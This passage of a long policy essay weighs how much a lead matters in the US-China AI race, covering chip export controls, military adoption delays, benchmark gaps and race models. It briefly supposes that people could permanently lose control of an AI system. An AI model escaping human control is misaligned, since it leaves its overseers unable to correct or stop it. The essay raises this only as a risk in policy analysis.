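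Fearon's argument seems right about conquest of a nuclear power, but it doesn't apply to countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. Fearon expects AI to make armies better at taking territory from such countries, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. They could suffer a disastrous loss to a rival whose lead is much smaller than the one Bostrom described.

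### A lead that compounds

A follower might avoid domination and still fall further behind every year. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper about competition between the United States and China, explains that a lab with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms, which let it do more with its chips. As AI does more of the research, a better model also helps build its successor. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in compute turns into a durable lead in AI.

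A simple calculation shows why people who expect fast progress worry about leads that sound short. Suppose two countries follow the same path, six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4

If capability doubles every two months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(6/2) = 8

If the leader is six months ahead, the follower's AI is about 70% as capable as the leader's in the slow case and about 12% as capable in the fast case. Capability has no natural unit, so these numbers make most sense for something countable, such as how much research a lab's AI systems can do in a day.

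The gap would widen during the change from slow to fast growth. Suppose that growth speeds up once AI can do most AI research, and that the leader reaches this level first and then doubles every two months. If the follower grows slowly until it reaches the same level six months later, the leader will be eight times ahead, and will stay eight times ahead if both then grow at the same rate. The gap keeps widening only if the follower grows more slowly than the leader even after automating its own research. For example, if a shortage of chips meant that the follower doubled only every three months, the gap would quadruple each year.

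This kind of loss therefore depends on whether a country is behind when AI takes over AI research, which could happen well before transformative AI. A country that is behind today but catches up by then loses little. If AI takes over research soon, followers have less time to catch up, and a current lead is more likely to last.

METR's study suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which is some evidence that the process has begun. The study does not show that Anthropic's rivals are falling behind, because they have coding agents too. Anthropic itself says that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their research, and as long as they can, a better American model helps them too.

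Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason for doubt. Extra compute and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it, and a follower could also use distillation. The United States has so far had far more compute than China, yet Anthropic says estimates put the best American models "at least several months ahead". Anthropic blames smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation for the lead not being larger. If it's right, stopping these leaks would let the lead compound. If the main cause is instead diminishing returns, stopping them would help less than Anthropic hopes.

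### First access to a dangerous capability

Even a rival's lead of a few months could be harmful if the rival developed a dangerous capability in that time. Anthropic's example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

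This loss is serious only if the rival's government gets the model and its hackers use it before defenders repair the weaknesses. If the capability comes six months earlier than expected, defenders have six months less to prepare. But the loss shrinks over time as defenders repair their systems or get a similar model of their own.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding accepts part of this argument. Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might force a lab to tell the government about those its model found. But the rules are vague about who has to report, and the ministry in charge might be unable to handle so many reports. Ding also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025, so whoever has such a model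 first can also use it for defence.

Fearon thinks a cyberattack on a country's military communications would probably disable them only temporarily. To gain a lasting advantage, the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. A cyber capability is therefore most harmful when the country that has it is ready to fight at the same time, or only wants to steal secrets.

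### Weeks or decades

A government that has a new model still needs time to put it to military use, but Anthropic thinks this delay is short. When a new model can find vulnerabilities, choose targets by itself or coordinate swarms of drones, it writes, a government can field that ability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that general-purpose technologies don't spread this quickly. These are technologies, such as electricity and the computer, that keep improving and have uses almost everywhere. Ding has studied more than ten of them and found that they take decades to spread.

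The evidence for the military part of Ding's argument comes mainly from electricity. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) traced how armed forces adopted electricity, and used submarines as a comparison because submarines had few uses outside war.

| Technology | First military version | Wide use | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | about 20 |
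| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | early 1870s | 1914 (half of the battle fleet) | about 40 |
| Submarines | 1900 | 1913 (all leading navies) | 13 |

Much of the delay came from people and organisations. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Factories also took decades to get the full benefit of electricity. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little, and the large gains came only after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

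Getting a technology first also did not guarantee much of an advantage. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for its forces to make full use of electricity. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which warns that one state could gain a monopoly on strategic power, notes that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany adopted tanks more systematically and had overtaken Britain by the Second.

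These dates make "weeks" look implausible for a whole army or navy. Ding and Dafoe expected general-purpose technologies to spread more slowly than submarines, but naval radio took only a year longer. The longest delays came when one branch after another had to adopt the technology. The dates are less damaging to Anthropic's narrower claim, which is about the time from a new model to its first use, whereas Ding measures how long a technology takes to change armed forces as a whole. A small unit can matter long before the rest of the military has changed. In the First World War, for example, British codebreakers read a secret German telegram, and its publication helped to bring the United States into the war.

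There is little modern evidence for "weeks". According to Ding, Anthropic's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding answers that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones, and that many problems remain before armies can use AI drones on a large scale.

The Pentagon wants to keep pace with AI companies such as Anthropic. In a January 2026 memo, it told officials to make sure that AI suppliers can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). In May, it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

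But putting a new model on a classified network is only the first step in adoption. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, complained that "too much of our data is stranded" in separate programs and databases, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Another senior official, Emil Michael, said the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Both men were arguing for their own reforms, so they had a reason to emphasize past failures, but the obstacles they describe resemble those Ding found in the history of electricity.

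The January memo also orders monthly internal reports on how quickly the Pentagon's leading AI projects get systems into use, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). These reports may provide better evidence, since they would show how much of the delay remains once the military has the model.

History could be a poor guide if AI starts to improve itself. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, but AI might write the software, reorganise the data and plan the changes that its own adoption requires. One reader of Ding's newsletter objected that Ding had not taken this possibility seriously. Ding accepts that recursive self-improvement could make AI different from earlier technologies, but doubts that it would remove the need for people to reorganise their work.

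Ding's evidence is an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code. Even this small team had to change how it worked. The engineers spent their time designing an environment for AI agents, explaining what they wanted and setting up ways to check the results. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", or poor-quality code. Ding asks how much longer such changes would take across a whole economy or military.

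*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), the original account, only partly supports Ding. Lopopolo estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. The Friday clean-ups also did not last. The engineers wrote down their standards, and agents now look for bad code and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Ding omits this example of AI doing some of the work of its own adoption. The whole reorganisation took five months.

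It was also an unusually easy case. The team began with no code, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that other projects could do the same without a similar investment. The engineers let agents merge code with few checks because mistakes were easy to correct. A mistake in a weapon that chooses its own targets can't be corrected in the same way. Drone swarms also need factories, supplies and trained crews. Fearon notes that even a brilliant weapon design leads to thousands of small decisions, made by people who want different things and know things that others don't.

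How soon a government could benefit from better AI probably depends on the capability. A government that already employs skilled hackers could plausibly use a better vulnerability-finding model within weeks, because the hackers already have targets and orders and mainly need new vulnerabilities. Using AI to coordinate drones would take longer, and rebuilding an army around AI would take years even if the AI were extremely good.

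Slow adoption might not favour the United States. Anthropic fears that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Ding thinks China is more likely to be the slower adopter, and points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

### Dependence on a rival's technology

A country can also lose influence without being attacked, if its companies and public services come to rely on a rival's data centres and models. The rival could then raise prices, withhold upgrades or write the technical rules. Anthropic worries that Huawei and Alibaba will build cheap data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and use them to run Chinese models that are slightly worse than American ones but good enough. This would give Beijing significant influence over those markets.

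The loss is serious only if customers find it hard to switch. Ding argues that the AI industry is too mixed for a purely American or purely Chinese system to be realistic. Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, for example, which suggests that switching models is fairly easy. Switching the data centre that runs them is probably harder, since someone has to pay for a new one.

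Anthropic also fears that Chinese technology would spread authoritarian government. Ding quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think such fears repeat the mistake many Americans made when they expected the internet to bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran. Yoo and Mueller doubt that Chinese infrastructure would make a government more repressive unless it had already chosen repression.

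A country that leads in neither chips nor models faces a different risk, which is dependence on a foreign supplier. It would depend on the United States in the future Anthropic hopes for, where American AI is "the backbone of the global economy", and may depend on China in the future Anthropic fears. It may strongly prefer one of these suppliers, but either could impose terms that it would struggle to refuse. Helping one of them win sooner would not solve that problem, so the country would do better to keep several suppliers and have models it can run on its own computers.

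Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some protection because the developer can't take them back. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open weights and keeping their best models private. If that continues, countries other than the two leaders will have fewer ways to avoid dependence.

Dependence on an AI supplier is only loosely related to when transformative AI arrives. It grows through years of purchases and contracts, and it can happen with today's models. Acting early helps to the extent that the first supplier is hard to replace, whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2040.

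### A race too close for safety work

The remaining loss comes from a close race and affects everyone, including the winner. Anthropic argues that if Chinese and American labs were neck and neck, companies would release models sooner and test them less, while governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country with a comfortable lead could be more careful. Aschenbrenner similarly recommended that the United States be able to "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right.

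There is good evidence that competition affects safety work. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, observed that companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Labs had become better at testing, which explains part of the change, but Brundage argues that it doesn't explain all of it, because companies were not catching more of the obvious problems before release. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each adopted a policy that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

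The pace of progress matters as much as the date. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Some protections also take a fixed amount of time to build. Brundage cites experts at RAND who thought AI companies were years away from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers, while the companies expected to have extremely capable systems in months to years.

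It's less clear that a national lead would help. Brundage's examples are about Western companies that mostly compete with one another, and that competition would continue even if China were two years behind. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead produces safer AI, and notes that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. The leading country would also have to choose to use the extra time to be cautious. If its government believed that a decisive strategic advantage was within reach, it might speed up instead.

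### Races with and without a finish line

Anthropic says the word "race" is misleading because there is no "finish line" after which one side has won for good. It expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word more strictly. They write that a race needs a clear goal and that "there is no GDP race". A decisive strategic advantage is the only thing they think could be such a goal.

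Of the five losses, only a decisive strategic advantage strictly requires that the race can end with someone dominating everyone else. If nobody can reach that position, a country that comes second can still recover.

If a compounding lead grows until the follower can never catch up, the race ends. If the returns to research diminish, or the follower can keep copying the leader, the race continues with one side usually ahead.

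Countries compete continually over first access and dependence. A country that is slow to get one cyber capability may be first to get the next, and one that depends on a supplier can replace it if it is willing to pay. These losses can be severe, but they come as many smaller setbacks, so there is no single date after which it is too late to act.

An AI race can displace safety work even if it has no finish line, and competitors may keep cutting corners indefinitely. The race could still reach a point of no return if people permanently lost control of an AI system, which would not be a victory for the country that got there first.

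## Chip export controls and who gains from a near or distant date

A government that fears falling behind can try to hold its rival back, as the United States has done since October 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The benefits should come within a few years, while some of the largest drawbacks may take a decade to appear. People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive therefore often disagree about whether the controls are wise.

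### Why officials chose chips

Researchers have long argued about whether data, algorithms or compute matters most to AI. Gupta and Reddie trace how compute came to look decisive. An influential early paper held that even simple methods work well with enough data. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computation beat methods that depend on human expertise in the long run. Scaling laws then made compute look like the best single predictor of a model's performance.

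Ben Buchanan, a security scholar who later worked in the Biden White House, called data, algorithms and compute the "AI Triad" and argued that compute gave the United States its most durable advantage. He considered data "overvalued and overhyped" as a way to hold back a rival. Algorithms are hard to keep secret because companies learn from each other's papers, products and former employees. Advanced chips come from a few companies in the United States and allied countries, and officials can inspect and stop shipments.

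The October 2022 rules, meant to slow China's military modernisation, limited a chip's processing power and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. The speed of data exchange matters because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips. The policy has changed direction several times since then. Gupta and Reddie recount these changes, as does *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

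| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China |
| January 2025 | Announces worldwide licensing, with quotas for many countries and controls on some trained models (the "AI Diffusion Rule") |
| May 2025 | The new administration says it will not enforce that rule |
| December 2025 | Permits sales of Nvidia's H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers, in return for a share of the revenue |
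| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and formally withdraws most of the January 2025 rule |

Chinese companies have had a reason to develop their own chips since 2022, but the United States has never fully cut off their supply of American chips. The United States may therefore face some of the long-term disadvantages of export controls without having gained the full short-term benefit.

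### Early benefits and late costs

Chip controls affect a rival in stages. Its purchases fall first, but it keeps the chips it already owns. The effect on its models comes later, when it has to cancel a data centre or shrink a training run. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model more than two years after the first controls. *Why America Wins*, a post by the AI Futures Project, attributes R1's success to a large purchase of chips just before the restrictions took effect.

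Companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gains revenue and experience. This makes little difference at first, since a chip industry takes many years to build. But if China eventually makes good chips in large numbers, the United States will have lost chip sales to China and the ability to cut off its supply.

Suppose controls start to work after one year and cut a rival's compute from half of the leader's to a fifth. Suppose also that they push the rival to make all its own chips by year 8, instead of relying on imports until year 15.

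| Transformative AI arrives after | Rival's position with controls | Rival's position without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Half the leader's compute | Half the leader's compute |
| 4 years | A fifth of the leader's compute | Half the leader's compute |
| 12 years | Makes its own chips, which the leader can't restrict | Half the leader's compute, and the leader can still cut it off |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why export controls can make sense if AI arrives at one date and not at another. Controls help most if AI arrives after they take effect and before the rival can replace the missing chips, so a very near date weakens the case for them as much as a distant one does.

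The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expected little change through 2027. Yet its scenario puts China only three to six months behind, because the gap depends on how much compute goes into a single project. In the scenario, China gathers two thirds of its chips into one national effort with 10% of the world's compute, while American chips remain spread across companies and the leading one has 15% to 20%. The United States has five times as much compute as China, but its leading project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier training runs, that difference puts China's project three to five months behind, which is close to the group's own figure.

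The group expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, when SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would still be trying to catch up. If the United States keeps enforcing its controls poorly, the group thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. China's plentiful electricity would also matter more once it had more chips to power. The group concedes that if the explosion comes only in the 2030s, "China will be in a strong position".

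*Why America Wins* is less convincing when it dismisses China's supply of researchers. The group's model gives a lab a thousand times as much research talent and finds that progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers have to share a fixed amount of compute. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would barely register. But if the returns to talent followed the same curve throughout, that advantage would speed up research by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.9. This is about as large as the compute advantage that the scenario gives the leading American company. (The group also doubts that China has more talent, since the United States recruits from the whole world.)

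### Sprinters and marathoners

Strategists who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive also disagree about how much to sacrifice for AI. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes three camps in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025). Sprinters expect human-level AI soon and think the first country to get it will keep its advantage, perhaps permanently. Marathoners expect AI to change one industry after another over many years. Skeptics think human-level AI is decades away, if it comes at all, and worry about a bubble.

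Sprinters want a strict chip embargo and as many data centres as possible, even if the United States has to give up a new fighter jet or submarine to pay for them. Buchanan, who made the case for compute, belongs to this camp. Marathoners put more effort into adoption, electricity supply and alliances, including with India, whose engineers could help in a long competition. Skeptics would be happy to see China overinvest in AI, so they think chip controls may be counterproductive.

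Webster recommended the marathon approach for now, mainly because a government can speed up later if AI advances faster than expected. This is easier with budgets than with chips. A government can raise spending next year, but it can't retrieve chips that it has allowed a rival to buy, and new controls take time to affect the rival's models. It also can't undo a foreign chip industry that its controls helped to create. Because both mistakes are hard to reverse, a government has to make some judgement about dates before it decides on export controls.

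Webster also based this choice on the view, in August 2025, that human-level AI was unlikely in the near term. Many forecasts now give earlier dates, so someone who accepted the division into three camps in 2025 could reasonably be closer to the sprinters now.

### Anthropic's closing window

Anthropic makes the sprinters' case in its *2028* paper of May 2026, which imagines two futures. In the one Anthropic wants, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, closed off overseas data centres, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing. When an American lab makes a breakthrough that year, Chinese labs can't match it until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules for the technology.

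In the other scenario, the United States leaves the gaps in its chip export controls open or relaxes the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China compensates by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

Anthropic's main evidence is about chips. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also lacks the most advanced machines for printing chips and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. One study estimated that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington closed the gaps in its export controls.

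Anthropic does not show how this would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the figure is plausible. If compute grows fivefold a year, an elevenfold advantage equals about 18 months of growth. This calculation leaves out spillover, which would shorten the lead, and assumes that each country's labs use similar shares of its compute.

The chip figures are weaker support for the claim that time is running out. If Huawei's output is falling from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, the American advantage is growing without any new policy. Huawei may still be growing, because its share would halve if its output rose by a quarter in a year while Nvidia's rose 2.5-fold. The case for urgency therefore has to rest on when transformative AI is expected. Anthropic expects it to have arrived by 2028 and AI to do more and more of the research, so it thinks a lead established now would last. It calls 2026 a likely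 "breakaway opportunity for American AI".

In ChinAI, Ding points out that Amodei published an earlier version of the same argument in January 2025. At that time, Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027. Ding asks why the date has moved to 2028, and writes that people in AI governance have been predicting since at least 2017 that AGI is two years away.

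Anthropic's forecast has changed less than Ding suggests. Anthropic says it expects transformative AI to "have arrived" by 2028, which would also be true if it came in 2027. Amodei's essay of June 2026 points to 2027 or 2028, so the forecast has moved back by perhaps a year over the past year and a half. Other forecasters have moved their dates earlier over the past year, and AI has improved very quickly, so a history of premature predictions is weak evidence that this one is wrong.

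Ding's complaint is stronger as an argument about policy. If a government justifies controls with a two-year window and then renews them when the window moves, the controls are in practice permanent. A government adopting such controls should weigh the drawbacks of keeping them for ten years, even if it thinks AI will probably arrive sooner.

### The case against controls over ten years

Ding thinks AI will take at least a decade to change the balance of power, because militaries and economies are slow to adopt new technology. In that time, export controls could help China build an independent advanced chip industry. They could also lead foreign suppliers to reorganise to escape later American controls. A few years' lead in models that neither country had yet learned to use well would hardly make up for a permanent loss of American influence.

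Anthropic answers that China was trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls, through its "Made in China 2025" strategy and its national chip investment fund. Its chipmakers are still well behind. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company also dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

Beijing wanted a chip industry regardless of the controls, but the controls may have given Chinese chipmakers something that subsidies could not, which is customers who had to use their chips. Chinese labs usually prefer Nvidia's chips, but if they can't get them, they have to make Huawei's work, report their faults and write software for them. The same reasoning supports selling H200s to China, since labs that can buy them need Huawei less.

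Selling chips to China also has long-term drawbacks. In Anthropic's bad scenario, American chips meet so much of China's domestic demand that Huawei can export its own chips to poorer countries. Ding's argument therefore doesn't show that a distant date makes free trade in chips the best policy.

The argument that export controls strengthen China's own chip industry applies less clearly to chipmaking equipment. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese factories more customers, while a ban on equipment makes it harder for those factories to serve them. The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead could almost disappear by 2030 if enforcement is poor, but last beyond 2035 if enforcement is strict, including on equipment. If that is right, someone who expects AI to arrive late should care more about equipment than about chips. An equipment ban would still encourage China to develop its own machines,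 but they are among the most complicated in the world, and only one company, based in the Netherlands, has ever made the most advanced kind.

Strict enforcement would be cheap by the standards of defence policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the controls, had a budget of about $200 million when the AI Futures Project wrote about them. The group cites a recommendation by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) to spend another $57 million on enforcement.

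Tighter controls may also make cooperation harder. Ding mentions building checks into chips so that governments could verify that a rival was keeping an agreement about AI. China is less likely to accept such checks if it regards American chips as a weapon, and the checks would be of little use if China used its own chips, designed without them. Anthropic takes the opposite view, that China is more likely to negotiate about safety when it is far behind. Neither offers much evidence about how Beijing would respond.

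### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In spring 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own published results suggested a gap of about two months.

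The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and fits them to the results so that the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

It then checks when the American model with the same ability came out. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and the best American model 100%. On CAISI's private test of software engineering, they scored 44% and 78%. A test that is too easy hides the difference between strong models because they all do well on it. Public questions may also have appeared in a model's training data. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its eight-month estimate more reliable than DeepSeek's two-month estimate.

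China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, reported in October that the gap between US and Chinese AI had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. This is less reassuring for Chinese labs than it looks, because a 3% gap can amount to a lag of many months if the test is close to its ceiling.

The Chinese lab Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 caused similar confusion. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) cited tests of front-end coding and said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted the next day that even on the benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35.

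British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous to a weakly defended company.

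By the end of the year the gap between the best American and Chinese models seemed to be growing. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reported on 8 December that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. The best one scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In January the gap had been four points, but that was on an older version of the index, which gave less weight to private questions and long, complex tasks. On the new version, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. A single strong American release can cause a jump like that, so the wider gap may not last.

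Chinese labs have trailed American ones by surprisingly little. A fivefold advantage in compute would give a 12-month lead if compute were all that mattered, and the difference between individual companies can be larger. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek, which on the same calculation would put DeepSeek more than two years behind. Either Chinese labs use compute much more efficiently, or they get a great deal of uncounted help from American chips and models.

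### Ways round the controls

Smugglers get some chips into China despite the export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they took $3 billion worth through Malaysia. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Renting chips was easier, because the law restricted their sale but not their remote use. A Chinese company could train a model on banned chips in a data centre outside China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models this way in Southeast Asia.

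Distillation also reduces the need for chips. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. A lab still needs a certain amount of compute to use those answers, so tighter chip controls would make distillation less effective too. Ding is wary of Anthropic's broad language about distillation and points to researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that such language could hurt AI developers in the United States.

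The November 2026 rule mainly covers rented computing power. Its stated purpose is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips, so the rule covers projects far smaller than a frontier training run. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the rule.

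Five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need licences for advanced chips. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if they want to continue.

Most chip controls take effect slowly, but controls on rented chips can take effect quickly. A lab keeps the chips it has bought, but it can lose a rented data centre as soon as the contract ends. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese lab, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and may now have to wait until 2027. Some of the lost compute may go to American companies, since data centres in Asia have started looking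 for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the companies' prospects in even bleaker terms, but the new export rule can account for only part of their trouble. One of the Business Times sources blamed Z.AI's delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, which didn't depend on the rule. The rule also can't have contributed much to the gap Huxiu reported in December, because it was less than three weeks old at the time. Its effect should show in the Chinese models of 2027, though by then the labs may have found other ways to get chips. If transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, even a temporary delay could matter a great deal.

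### What compute controls miss

Export controls can slow Chinese labs without stopping China from building dangerous weapons with AI. Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy has confused these two aims. Officials justified the controls by pointing to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but wrote rules about chips because chips are easy to count. They never defined what would make an AI system a weapon. When the government decided to allow H200 sales to China, it had no agreed test of whether the sales were dangerous, and the debate shifted to industry and trade.

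Gupta and Reddie also note that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with the rules. This is good evidence that limiting each chip's performance doesn't stop a capable lab from training strong models, but weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter, since DeepSeek had many of those chips.

They propose instead to define weapons by what an AI system can do or what its users intend, and to keep testing systems for dangerous abilities. This would describe the danger more accurately, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign government that kept its best models secret, whereas an inspector can find a shipment of chips without the buyer's cooperation.

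The criticism is most persuasive for weapons that need little compute. Chinese researchers have built a dataset called Zhousidun for training models to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such a model can run on modest hardware, so chip controls would do little to stop it whether transformative AI arrived in 2028 or 2040.

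## What happens when each side acts on fear of the other

Chip controls can slow a rival, but they also affect what its government believes. Officials in Beijing have to guess whether Washington is taking a precaution or trying to win a race, because the controls are consistent with both. If they suspect a race, they have a reason to speed up, which American officials can then cite as proof that they were right to worry.

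Both governments can end up racing this way even if each would prefer to go slowly. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes how this starts with a misunderstanding, when one side's "reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression".

### Two versions of the dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use points to show how supporters of racing see the choice. Country A's points come first, and only their order matters.

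| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Side A does better by racing, whatever side B does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that racing alone is worse than it looks, because a country that does so might lose control of its superintelligence or provoke an attack before finishing it. They call this a trust dilemma, because each country would rather hold back and races only if it thinks the other will race.

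Suppose that racing alone is worth 2.5 points instead of 4. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above 80%. Reassurance makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, but here one alarming speech or one secret data centre could start a race if it lowers a government's confidence that its rival will hold back from 85% to 75%.

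Which version is accurate depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is, and governments may disagree. A government that thinks the danger is small still sees a prisoner's dilemma, and a more worried rival that knows this should expect that government to race. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that governments convinced enough to fear AI would also be convinced that world power was at stake.

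### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competitors would cut their precautions. Their model has these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI.
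- The AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster that ruins everyone.
- A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The number *e* is the teams' enmity.

A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, so *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 10, the differences in ability are usually so large that skipping precautions doesn't change who wins.

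If two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and their actions depend on what information they have.

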